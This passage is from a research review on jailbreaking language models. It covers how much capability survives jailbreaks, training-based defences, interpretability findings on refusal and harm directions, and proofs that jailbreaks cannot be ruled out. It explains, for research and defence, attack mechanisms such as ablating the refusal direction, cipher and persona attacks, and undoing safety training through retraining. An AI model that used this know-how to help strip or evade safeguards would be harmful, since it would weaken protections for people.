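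They also propose a measure of resistance called the Safety-Net, the difference in unsafe reward between a model trained from the outset to be unsafe and a safety-trained model later optimised to be unsafe. A large gap would mean the safety training was hard to undo. They couldn't compute the gap directly, so they derived an upper limit on it and estimated that limit from how much the probability of an agreeable opening varied across ten altered prompts. Models with higher estimates generally resisted attacks better, but Pythia-7B scored fairly high and was still among the easiest to break. The theory allows for such exceptions, because a high upper limit doesn't guarantee a large gap.

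### How much ability survives

If refusal training erased knowledge, a jailbroken model would comply but give poor answers. This is hard to test on dangerous topics, because few people can safely check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues instead trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and marked their answers (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025). Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss they called the jailbreak tax.

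The loss of accuracy after a jailbreak depended heavily on the attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, the loss was close to zero when the attacker retrained the model or filled the prompt with many examples. It exceeded 90% when another model rephrased the questions. Since some attacks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, refusal training can't have erased the ability, and the worst losses must have come from the jailbreaks themselves.

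Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much accuracy newer models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The most capable, Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to maximum effort, lost 7.7%, which would lower a score of 80% to about 74%.

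Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the jailbreaks used. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question were much more likely to answer it correctly. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2023 that each new ability would give attackers another format to exploit. The jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across the five models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.0% on a set that mainly tests recall of biology. In a preliminary trial on a longer, multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%.

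Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to count on jailbreaks making it less capable. Their results support this, but they tested only Claude models, and Anthropic's current filters block most of the jailbreaks. The questions were also harmless, and the models would have answered them anyway, so the experiment measured how much the disguise interferes with reasoning, not whether forbidden knowledge remained after refusal training. Retraining provides better evidence on that point. Six updates on 100 examples are far too few to teach a model the contents of hundreds of forbidden answers, so the Llama model that Qi and colleagues retrained must have learned most of that material before. Researchers can also switch off refusals by removing a single direction from a model's activations, as "What changes inside a model when a jailbreak works" explains.

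### Training on attacks

The most direct remedy is to collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them, which can work very well against the attacks in the collection. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. One role-play prompt, popular online at the time, succeeded on 75% of their requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3. But other kinds of attack still broke Claude v1.3 on every request, and the training also made the model refuse even a harmless question when it came in a role-play prompt.

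More recent results suggest that mismatched generalisation is not inevitable for every attack format that training leaves out. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that learns to strengthen or weaken selected attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. When the only harmful training examples were plainly worded requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. About one attack in 28 still succeeded, and the model wrongly refused about 10% of the prompts in a test for excessive caution.

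### Training a model to reason about the rules

A refusal example shows a model what to do but not why. Deliberative alignment, a method introduced by OpenAI, trains the model to reason about the relevant rule before it replies. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) explains, the developer first gives a reasoning model a request and the written policy that applies to it, and the model writes out its reasoning and a reply. An automatic judge discards poor examples. The developer then removes the policy text and trains a model on the request, the reasoning and the reply, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. Reinforcement learning often follows.

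Pathmanathan and Huang used stronger reasoning models to train six small open models in this way, and found that unsafe replies persisted. The failures were often a matter of chance, since many requests that first got an unsafe reply got safe ones more than half the time when eight replies were sampled. The activations for unsafe replies were also closer to those of the original model, which suggests that these replies came from behaviour that the training had hidden but not removed. Picking the reply least like the original model's cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three sets of tests, but also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test.

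The visible reasoning may have less influence on whether a model refuses than it appears to. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict refusal using only the activations at the first token of the reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the probe identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations almost always led to the same outcome.

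Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Ri and colleagues found the same trade-off in six methods for training models to reason more safely. One of them, ThinkSafe, cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered from 86.9% to 30.9%, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another, STAR-1, cut the share of harmless requests that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused from 44.9% to 14.8%, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 26.5% to 71.7%.

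These rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose difficult requests, and much larger models may behave differently. In a minority of the passages where a model appeared to change its mind, the reasoning did shift the odds of a refusal, nearly always in the direction the text suggested. Ri and colleagues see this as a reason to look for training methods that reward passages with this effect.

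### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these remedies try to control what a model does with knowledge it already has. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data, to give models with published weights a safeguard that resists tampering. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't reveal that knowledge under any jailbreak, and a few retraining updates won't restore it. An attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

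Filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data works best for narrow, specialised knowledge. The developer has to decide before pretraining what counts as hazardous, and the same facts about a virus may matter to vaccine researchers. Someone who already has a dangerous document can paste it into the prompt and ask the model to explain it. Many harmful requests need no specialised knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive appeal for a charity can write one for a fraudster, even if the developer removed every fraud manual from its pretraining data.

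## What changes inside a model when a jailbreak works

At each token, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. If harmful requests tend to fall in one part of this space and harmless ones in another, the line between the centres of the two groups gives a direction. Anyone with access to the model's internals can measure how far a prompt lies along that direction, or push the activations either way along it and see whether the model behaves differently.

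### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the special tokens between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply, then subtracted one average from the other:

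**r** = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. In a real model, the direction usually involves many of the numbers. The researchers computed a candidate direction for every layer and token position, then kept the one that best controlled refusals on further prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least. The same subtraction works for other properties, including truthfulness, which "Detecting a false answer from the model's own signals" covers.

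A difference in averages shows only that the direction correlates with harmful prompts. To test whether it causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues edited the activations while the models ran. First, they removed the part of each activation that lay along the direction, which in the two-number example means setting the first number to zero. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Next, they added the direction while the models read harmless instructions, and the models refused those. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

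In these models, refusal depended on one dimension among thousands, even though developers had trained it over several rounds. Someone who has the weights can permanently remove this dimension without retraining the model or using examples of harmful answers. After this change, Alibaba's Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of 159 forbidden requests, up from 7%. Meta's Llama-2 7B did so for 23% with its usual system prompt and 80% without it, and an attacker who runs the model can leave the system prompt out. The models kept most of their other abilities, which fits the evidence that refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

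An attacker who can only type prompts has to use them to influence the same activations. Arditi and colleagues found that machine-optimised suffixes, strings of near-gibberish that a search program adds to a request, suppressed activation along the refusal direction at the tokens just before the reply.

### More than one direction

Removing one direction can stop refusals even if other directions also influence them. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that refusal involves cones of directions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions, each in a positive amount, and every direction inside it can control refusal. Directions at right angles to each other may not be separate mechanisms, because later layers can combine them, so Wollschläger and colleagues also had to check for such indirect effects.

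*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 types and computed a direction for each. The types included refusals on safety grounds, for lack of ability, and because the request was too vague. The directions differed, though those for safety and content rules were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The paper proposes that all the types share a core of internal features, while features specific to each type shape the style of the refusal. Removing a single direction left other components of refusal in place.

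The single direction described in 2024 therefore seems to be a good summary of a refusal mechanism with several parts. It's still useful, because moving activations along it reliably changes whether a model refuses. But a defence that monitors only this direction could miss an attack that works through another.

### Registering harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts that their models refused with harmless ones that they answered. A direction found this way could represent "this is harmful", "I will refuse", or a mixture of both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

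One study compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the special tokens that close the user's turn, the same request resembled harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore reflect whether the request is harmful at the first position and whether the model will refuse it at the second.

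Pushing activations along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

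A reader of the team's LessWrong post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, so if the refusal direction produces "No" here, it may not represent declining at all. The team replied that the direction may act at a shallow level, by making refusal words more likely, and that it's an open question whether models also represent the idea of declining. The objection doesn't undermine the main result, because the two directions still had different effects on the same question.

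For several jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harm signal stayed high. Retraining a model to comply also left its harm signal mostly unchanged. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. So a network can contain the information that a request is harmful even when it is about to comply. Zhao and colleagues call this the model's "belief", but they measured which group of earlier prompts the activations most resemble.

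### Different attacks suppress different signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, asked which of the two signals various jailbreaks suppress. They took the harm and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and measured successful jailbreaks of three types along both. One type gives the model a persona, another has a second model reword the request until it looks acceptable, and a third disguises the request as computer code. On Llama-3.1-8B, each type left a different pattern at the end of the prompt:

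| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high |
| Persona | high | suppressed |
| Rewording | below zero | high |
| Disguised as code | near zero | near zero |
| Harmless request | near zero | near zero |

These patterns appeared across many of the network's layers, though the two directions are distinct only in some of them. In Llama, they are similar around layer 12 and diverge most between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the attacks were less clearly separated. Code attacks again looked harmless, but persona and rewording attacks kept moderate to high values of both signals.

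The rewording result doesn't fit well with the idea that the refusal direction decides whether a model refuses. After rewording, the refusal signal was high but the model complied, whereas Arditi and colleagues had caused refusals by adding a refusal direction. Perhaps the signal was weaker than the one they added, or later layers also need the harm signal to produce a refusal. The measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

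Chua and colleagues then looked at the first 32 tokens of each reply. While the model was writing harmful answers to persona and rewording attacks, the harm and refusal signals were as strong as in other harmful answers. Both were weaker for code attacks, but the harm signal was still visible. The refusal signal doesn't redirect the answer at this stage, which Chua and colleagues attribute to the model having already begun to comply. Shallow refusal training would produce this, because it mostly changes a reply's opening tokens. The harm signal may partly reflect the subject of the text rather than an assessment of it, because the researchers found its direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones.

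The study's proposed remedy, also called HARC, trains the two signals to rise together. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty includes

max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>refusal</sub>)

where each *p* measures how closely the activations align with a direction and *m* is the required minimum. The penalty is zero only when both signals reach *m*. A matching term applies during the reply, and others discourage changes to the model's ordinary answers.

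If jailbreaks work by separating harm from refusal, this training should help most against attacks that leave one signal intact. The results partly support this. On Llama-3.1-8B, the training cut the rewording attack's success rate from 47% to 6%, but the code attack's only from 35% to 29%. Code produces almost no signal at the end of the prompt, so the training has little to strengthen. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen.

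But ordinary training on the same harmful and harmless prompts reduced the rewording attack's success rate on Llama to 5%, slightly lower than HARC did. Much of the protection may therefore have come from the examples rather than from linking the signals. HARC had a clearer advantage in avoiding needless refusals. On one test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the HARC-trained Llama refused 3.5%, compared with 24% after ordinary training and 11% before either kind of training. Someone with the weights can undo HARC by retraining on about 160 harmful examples, and Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against attackers who know how it works.

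### Where role-play breaks the link

HARC's measurements on Llama suggest that under persona attacks, the model still represents a request as harmful, but this has little influence on whether it refuses. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for the point where this influence weakens. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into the same role-play prompt. Four such role-play prompts cut refusal rates in four open models from 41–99% to 0–10%.

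For each pair, the difference in activations shows how strongly the model distinguishes harmful from harmless content. Chowdhury and colleagues computed the average difference without role-play, **r**, and with it, **d**, then compared them using

ρ = (**d** · **r**) / |**r**|²

The value ρ is 1 if the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 if none of it remains there. When role-play had overturned a refusal, the late layers of three models kept most of the difference at the tokens of the request, where ρ was 0.75 to 0.80, but little of it at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, where ρ was 0.09 to 0.14.

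When the model refused despite the role-play, ρ at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30, about two or three times as high as when it complied. That is still a large drop, so role-play weakens the distinction even when it fails. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the fading but don't claim to have found the mechanism that carries harm information from one place to the other. Their comparison was also flawed, because the plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. However, Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

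To test whether the fading matters, the researchers added the missing difference back at the start of the reply. With the best settings, the models refused every request. When the researchers removed the difference from plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 97% of them. These figures probably overstate the effect, since the researchers used the same requests to compute the edits and to test them.

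Results were more modest on requests set aside for testing, and they showed that parts of a role-play prompt depend on one another. Adding a fictional or professional scenario to a prompt that already had task and output instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points on average. Adding those instructions to a scenario raised it by 54 points, and adding a persona to both raised it by another 12. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations to cancel the scenario's effect, harmful compliance fell by 37 to 72 points in three models and by 13 in the fourth.

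Researchers traced much of the scenario's effect in Llama-3.1-8B to three attention heads in one layer. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those recorded without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56 points. Doing the same with random groups of heads didn't reproduce the drop. Inserting the three heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario into a run without it raised compliance by only 20 points, so these heads don't account for the whole effect.

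None of these edits cleanly repaired the link between harm and refusal. Cancelling the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, so an edit that restores refusals may just make the model more likely to refuse any request.

### Do jailbreaks share one mechanism?

If every jailbreak worked through the same internal change, a defence against that change could stop attacks nobody has invented yet. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) present evidence that jailbreaks share much of their mechanism. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector" by averaging the difference in activations between a request with the jailbreak and the same request without it. They then subtracted one type's vector from a model's activations while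 it answered prompts that had already succeeded with that type or others, so the starting success rate was 100%.

On four models that were easy to jailbreak, subtracting a jailbreak vector brought the average jailbreak success rate to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. Even the vector from machine-optimised gibberish worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences, and adding jailbreak vectors to plain requests could cause harmful answers. The pattern held on three Llama models that were harder to jailbreak, although the samples were small.

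Ball and colleagues suspected that the shared element was a weaker harm signal, so they removed the harm direction from each vector and repeated the test. On Vicuna 13B, an older open model, the average jailbreak success rate after subtracting the vectors rose from 2% to 48%, so the vectors lost most of their protective effect. On MPT 7B, it rose only from 5% to 7%. The harm signal fell in most successful jailbreaks, but the size of the fall didn't predict how often an attack worked. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harm signal is a central mechanism, though not the only one.

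Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a different conclusion by trying to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. Their dataset of 10,800 attempts combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods. They trained probes on five open models to predict, from the activations at the last token of a prompt, whether the attempt would work. When the test prompts used attack methods from the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% for three models, compared with 50% for guessing.

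Kirch and colleagues then left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data and tested the probe on that method. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% for four of the models, depending on the model and the kind of probe, so some probes did worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed higher, at 74% to 79%, only for Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

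Their other experiment suggests that these features don't lie along straight lines. They used probes to guide changes to the activations while models read 100 plain harmful requests. Changes guided by a linear probe reduced compliance from 21% to 15%, and changes guided by a small neural network that could detect curved patterns reduced it to 5%. A single vector can't fully represent a curved pattern, so Ball and colleagues may have captured only the part of each jailbreak that a straight line can describe.

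The measurements are compatible because Ball and colleagues tested whether one change can undo many jailbreaks, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether the signs that one attack will succeed also apply to another. Suppose every jailbreak eventually lowers the refusal signal, but one uses a persona and another uses a cipher. Subtracting a common vector could then block both, even though a probe trained to detect effective personas would be useless on ciphers.

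The stronger interpretations do conflict, and neither is firmly established. Kirch and colleagues describe the features as "non-overlapping", which is hard to reconcile with the similarity of Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the jailbreak vectors averaged between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four main models. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

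However, the fact that one vector blocks many jailbreaks doesn't prove that they work the same way. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even questions about yoga, so a vector that pushes towards refusal would block most jailbreaks however they worked. Ball and colleagues checked their harm direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction has this effect. The "harm suppression" in Ball and colleagues' results may therefore be partly refusal suppression. That would also help explain why the harm signal stayed high under HARC's persona attack. The best-supported view is that many jailbreaks have a similar effect on refusal but produce it in different ways.

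### How far the findings extend

Researchers need access to a model's activations for this work, so nearly all of it uses open models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion, and Chua and colleagues repeated their main tests on models of 70 and 72 billion. The largest commercial models are trained differently and often reason at length before replying. Their developers could run the same experiments, but outsiders can't check whether the same directions exist in these models or matter as much.

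Even two models trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 models, each with a billion parameters, on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The models were pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Two copies of each pretrained model then received the same safety training, with different seeds for the order of the examples.

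They then measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts worked, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. Two models from the same pretraining run scored 0.984. Two from different runs on the same data scored 0.811, barely higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. The same attack template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

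A correlation of 0.811 still means the models had a lot in common, partly because all of them tended to refuse the plainest requests and fail against the strongest templates. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and request, the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The finer details of which jailbreak works on which request therefore depend heavily on chance events in pretraining. The models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent. But a researcher who identifies the attention heads behind a jailbreak in one model can't assume that the same heads are responsible in another, even one trained on the same data.

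## Whether jailbreaks can be ruled out in principle

Experiments on existing models can't settle whether a future model could resist every jailbreak. Since 2023, several teams have tried to answer the question with proofs, and most have concluded that developers can't make a useful model or filter completely safe. The proofs depend on assumptions about the model, the attacker or the filter, and some of these assumptions are much more realistic than others.

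### A mixture of two sources

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. It is as if the model picked a source at random before the first word, choosing the bad one with a small probability α, and that source then wrote everything. Their main theorem has four premises:

1. The probability the model gives to any passage is α times its probability under the bad source plus (1 − α) times its probability under the good one, and α is greater than zero.
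2. The bad source behaves badly after every possible prompt.
3. In text written by the bad source, each further sentence is on average likelier under that source than under the good one, by at least some fixed factor.
4. The user can enter a long enough prompt.

Therefore, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad source.

This follows from Bayes' rule. A prompt *s* multiplies the odds on the bad source by how much likelier *s* is under that source:

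odds after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × *P*<sub>bad</sub>(*s*)/*P*<sub>good</sub>(*s*)

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is four times more likely under the bad source. Ten sentences multiply the odds of the bad source by 4^10, or about 1.05 million, making them about even. After fifteen sentences the odds are about 1,000 to 1, and the model continues almost exactly as the bad source would.

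If the premises hold, better training makes jailbreaking only slightly harder. The length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making α a thousand times smaller adds five sentences. Having the model write 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one also adds about five. Wolf and colleagues found that a system prompt written in the voice of the good source helps more, because the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Conversation also slows the attacker down, since each polite refusal is further evidence for the good source.

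Premises 1 and 2 together make a strong claim, although premise 1 alone assumes little, since any probability distribution can be written as a weighted sum of others. Suppose a model misbehaves at random in one sentence out of a million, regardless of what came before. It would produce ten bad sentences in a row with probability 10^−60, whereas a mixture in which α is one in a million and the bad source always misbehaves would do so with probability one in a million. No mixture with a fixed α can match the first model as the runs get longer, and no prompt would make that model any worse. The proof therefore requires both that the model has some chance of misbehaving and that bad text makes more bad text likely.

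Real models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues retrained a copy of Llama 2 13B, a post-trained open model, to express disagreeable attitudes, and used the copy in place of the bad source. The original model turned disagreeable after being given roughly three sentences written by the copy, about as many as their fitted values predicted. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The copy is only a stand-in, since nobody knows how to extract a bad source from a real model, and adopting a disagreeable tone is very different from giving forbidden instructions.

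Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, provide better evidence for the Bayesian part of the argument. They used post-training to suppress a behaviour, then tried to bring it back by filling the prompt with examples of it. A formula derived from Bayes' rule accurately predicted when the behaviour would return. This supports the mixture picture for attacks that rely on many examples, but not necessarily for ciphers or machine-optimised gibberish.

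Every real system limits prompt length, so premise 4 could fail, but only a very tight limit would protect the model. If each sentence gave four-to-one evidence, a limit of 1,000 sentences would protect the model only if α were below about 10^−602. Length limits would matter more if each new sentence gave weaker evidence than the last.

### Safety as a small target

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without dividing the model in two. They divide the prompt instead, into a concept (what the user wants to know about) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker can change the query but not the concept. Their argument considers all the replies a model might give about one harmful concept:

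1. A model that has learned its training text well gives harmful replies to harmful requests, because that text contains such replies.
2. Post-training makes the harmful replies less probable but leaves them among those the model can give.
3. Harmful replies are numerous compared with safe ones, since there are many ways to write out the same instructions.
4. Post-training doesn't concentrate the model's probabilities deep inside the safe range.
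5. By rewording the query, the attacker can shift those probabilities some distance ε towards harmful replies.

Therefore, the attacker will probably find a jailbreak.

Su and colleagues proved a version of premise 1. They measure a model's error as the largest gap between the probability it gives to any set of replies and the true probability of that set. If harmful requests make up a share *h* of the training prompts, the average error on them is at most the overall average error divided by *h*. With an overall error of 0.001 and a share of 1%, the error on harmful requests is at most 0.1. A model that imitates human writing well overall must therefore also imitate the harmful parts fairly well. This fits the behaviour of pretrained models, which answer most harmful requests.

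The second half of the argument is geometrical. Su and colleagues count a model as jailbroken when the total probability of harmful replies is at least a small threshold *p*, because an attacker can then expect to get one in about 1/*p* attempts. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies, half of them harmful, and *p* is 1%. If someone chose the 1,000 probabilities at random, the harmful replies would nearly always get about half of the total and almost never less than 1%. The safe range, in which they get less than 1%, is therefore a tiny fraction of all the possible ways to assign the probabilities. The attacker can't jailbreak the model if it starts more than ε from the edge of the safe range, but that part of the range is even smaller.

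Under the theorem, the attacker's chance of success is at least 1 − γ*v*. Here *v* is an upper limit on the fraction of possible models that are out of the attacker's reach, and γ measures how many times as likely training is as random choice to produce one of those models. If *v* is one in a billion and γ is 1, the attacker's chance of failure is at most one in a billion.

But developers don't choose a model's probabilities at random. If training put every model safely out of an attacker's reach, γ would be at least a billion, and the theorem would guarantee only that the attacker's chance of success is zero or more, which is no guarantee. Su and colleagues call the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but premise 4 still has to be established separately. They have proved that safe choices of probabilities are a very small fraction of the possible ones, and refusal training is meant to produce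 those safe choices.

The other premises also mean little without numbers. Language models give nearly every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so a harmful reply is possible in the sense of premise 2 even if the model would produce one only once in the lifetime of the universe. Premise 5 assumes an attacker with a certain amount of power, but how much power real attackers have is part of what the argument was meant to settle.

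Su and colleagues say premise 2 holds partly because of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during preference training. They changed the penalty so that, for harmful requests, it keeps the model close to what the starting model writes when a safety instruction comes before the request. The average success rate across direct requests and ten kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. These reductions are modest, so the penalty can't be the whole problem.

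### Directions that escape refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the weakness in the network's structure. They imagine an attacker who can smoothly adjust the numbers that represent each token. Some small adjustments move the model from refusing towards answering without changing how it represents the harmful meaning of the request. They call these refusal-escape directions.

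For example, suppose a prompt consists of two numbers, and its harmful meaning depends only on the first. The model's tendency to answer rises by 3 for each unit added to the first number and by 1 for each unit added to the second, so it rises fastest in the direction (3, 1). Removing the part that changes the meaning leaves (0, 1), the refusal-escape direction. An attacker can keep increasing the second number until the model answers, without changing the request's meaning. If the second number had no effect on answering, the escape direction would be zero, and the attacker could get an answer only by asking for something less harmful.

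To find where these directions come from, Chen and colleagues work backwards through the network from the signal that separates answering from refusing. At each step they split the signal's sensitivity into a part that runs through the harmful meaning and a remainder. Part of the remainder is present from the start, because the signal at the end of the network doesn't line up perfectly with the harmful meaning. Each earlier operation can add more if some of the sensitivity that runs through the harmful meaning after the operation falls outside it before the operation. Carrying each contribution back to the input and adding them up gives the refusal-escape direction exactly. This follows from the chain rule of calculus, so it holds for any differentiable network once someone has specified which directions carry the harmful meaning.

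The contributions come from five places: the mismatch at the end, the attention layers, the feed-forward layers, the steps that rescale activations, and the connections that add each layer's input to its output. Training can shape the attention and feed-forward layers freely. The other three contributions vanish only if particular equations hold, so the flexible layers have to cancel them. The argument for a trade-off then runs:

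1. Removing the escape directions completely requires the flexible layers to act in one specific way on every input in some harmful region.
2. Giving useful answers requires them to act in a specific way on every input in some harmless region.
3. Both actions are analytic functions, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, across one connected region that contains the harmful and harmless inputs.
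4. The two required actions are not the same function.

Therefore, no setting of the weights can meet both requirements.

The proof uses the fact that if two analytic functions agree on any small open region, they must agree everywhere in the connected region around it. The layers' behavior near harmful requests therefore determines their behavior near harmless ones.

This argument works only because the theorem is about perfect cancellation. The function 1/(1 + *e*^(−100*x*)) is analytic, yet it is below 10^−21 whenever *x* is less than −0.5 and within 10^−21 of 1 whenever *x* is more than 0.5. Similarly, a network could nearly cancel its escape directions around harmful requests while behaving very differently elsewhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that practical defences may only need to make these directions small enough, and that they haven't proved premise 4 for every real model.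 Premise 2 is also doubtful, because different internal computations can produce equally useful answers. Real attackers also have to type whole tokens, so there may be an escape direction that no text can follow.

Chen and colleagues also gradually turned refused prompts into successful jailbreaks in experiments on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In many cases the model began to comply within the first 5% of the change, and nearly all of the shift towards answering lay along the escape direction. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because they treated the harmful meaning as a single direction, computed from the original prompt, in a space with many thousands of dimensions. Most changes to a prompt would lie almost entirely outside any one direction and so would count as escapes.

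### Filters that judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to doubt that any separate filter can catch everything harmful that an unsafe model lets through.

The first concerns computer code. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some property such as being malicious, so a filter that screens code can't always be right. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also allows for a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't verify as safe, which would block some harmless programs but let no malicious ones through.

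Their second argument applies to outputs of limited length:

1. A coded version of a forbidden text is as forbidden as the original, if the recipient can decode it.
2. The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes.
3. The filter screens only the output and has no record of which codes the user knows.

Therefore, the filter must permit either every output or none.

Any permitted text could be a forbidden one in code. For example, a code could swap a particular cake recipe with a particular set of weapon instructions, so that the recipe encodes the instructions. But the user would already need the instructions to choose that code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a realistic attacker needs a code they can choose without knowing the output in advance, such as ordinary encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block, though this also blocks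 some legitimate uses. Premise 3 is also easy to avoid, because a filter that reads the prompt along with the output can look for the request to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict impossibility proof doesn't cover such filters. But premise 2 has become more realistic since 2023, because newer models can handle ciphers that older ones couldn't.

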